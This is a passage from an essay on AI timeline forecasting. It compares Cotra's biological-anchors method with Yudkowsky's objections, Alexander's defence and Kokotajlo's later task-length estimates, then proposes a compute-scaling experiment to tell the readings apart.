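The LessWrong reply that compared Cotra's method with back-of-the-envelope estimation maintains that Yudkowsky's objection to the method still stands. Alexander had defended the extreme anchors by arguing that they roughly cancel out. The reply compares this to an economist who forecasts ordinary growth by averaging in the return of Christ and the arrival of rich aliens. Even if those two scenarios cancelled out, you would doubt the rest of the economist's work. This is a fair reason to distrust the anchors, but it doesn't explain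 the error in the date, which came mostly from a study of image recognition, not biology.

The reply also disputes Alexander's view that no new paradigm has appeared. Alexander counts reasoning training, and the extra computation models now use while answering, as a "kink" in the trend in 2024. According to the reply, this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it altered how developers turn computation into ability. One reader answered that it gave about two years of progress almost for free, but that answering with ever more computation soon costs more than hiring a person. Both descriptions seem reasonable, since Yudkowsky never said how large a change had to be to count as a new paradigm, and he had allowed that AI might arrive soon with technology much like that of 2021. He also gave no date of his own and said only that Cotra's was too late, which was easier to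 get right than a specific date.

Kokotajlo has moved away from the biological part of the method. According to the LessWrong reply, he kept Cotra's framework but replaced her anchors with his own estimates of the computation required. His own statements largely support this. He has said that everyone's forecasts should be variations on her model, but he argued that transformative AI would need much less computation with 2020 methods than she had assumed. In 2025 he confirmed he saw his later work as building on hers, though another participant in the discussion thought it obviously didn't.

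The AI Futures team, which Kokotajlo leads, now also considers the length of tasks AI can complete. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's guess that AI will seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take people somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. That threshold is based on the work AI has to do, and estimating it doesn't require counting synapses.

### Separating the two readings

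For most of this period, computation and methods improved together, as engines and the knowledge of wings did before 1903. The fall in loss since GPT-3.5 fits Kokotajlo's reading better than Yudkowsky's, because developers kept getting large gains from the same broad kind of network. The models of 2025 and 2026 that did more with less training computation fit the knowledge reading better. Neither pattern shows what would have happened if only computation or only methods had improved.

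A developer could come much closer to an answer by training a model with GPT-3's design and methods but a thousand times the computation, and seeing whether its loss and usefulness levelled off. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, so one month there would be enough. But a company has little reason to use its best hardware for a month to train a model it expects to be worse than the ones it already sells.
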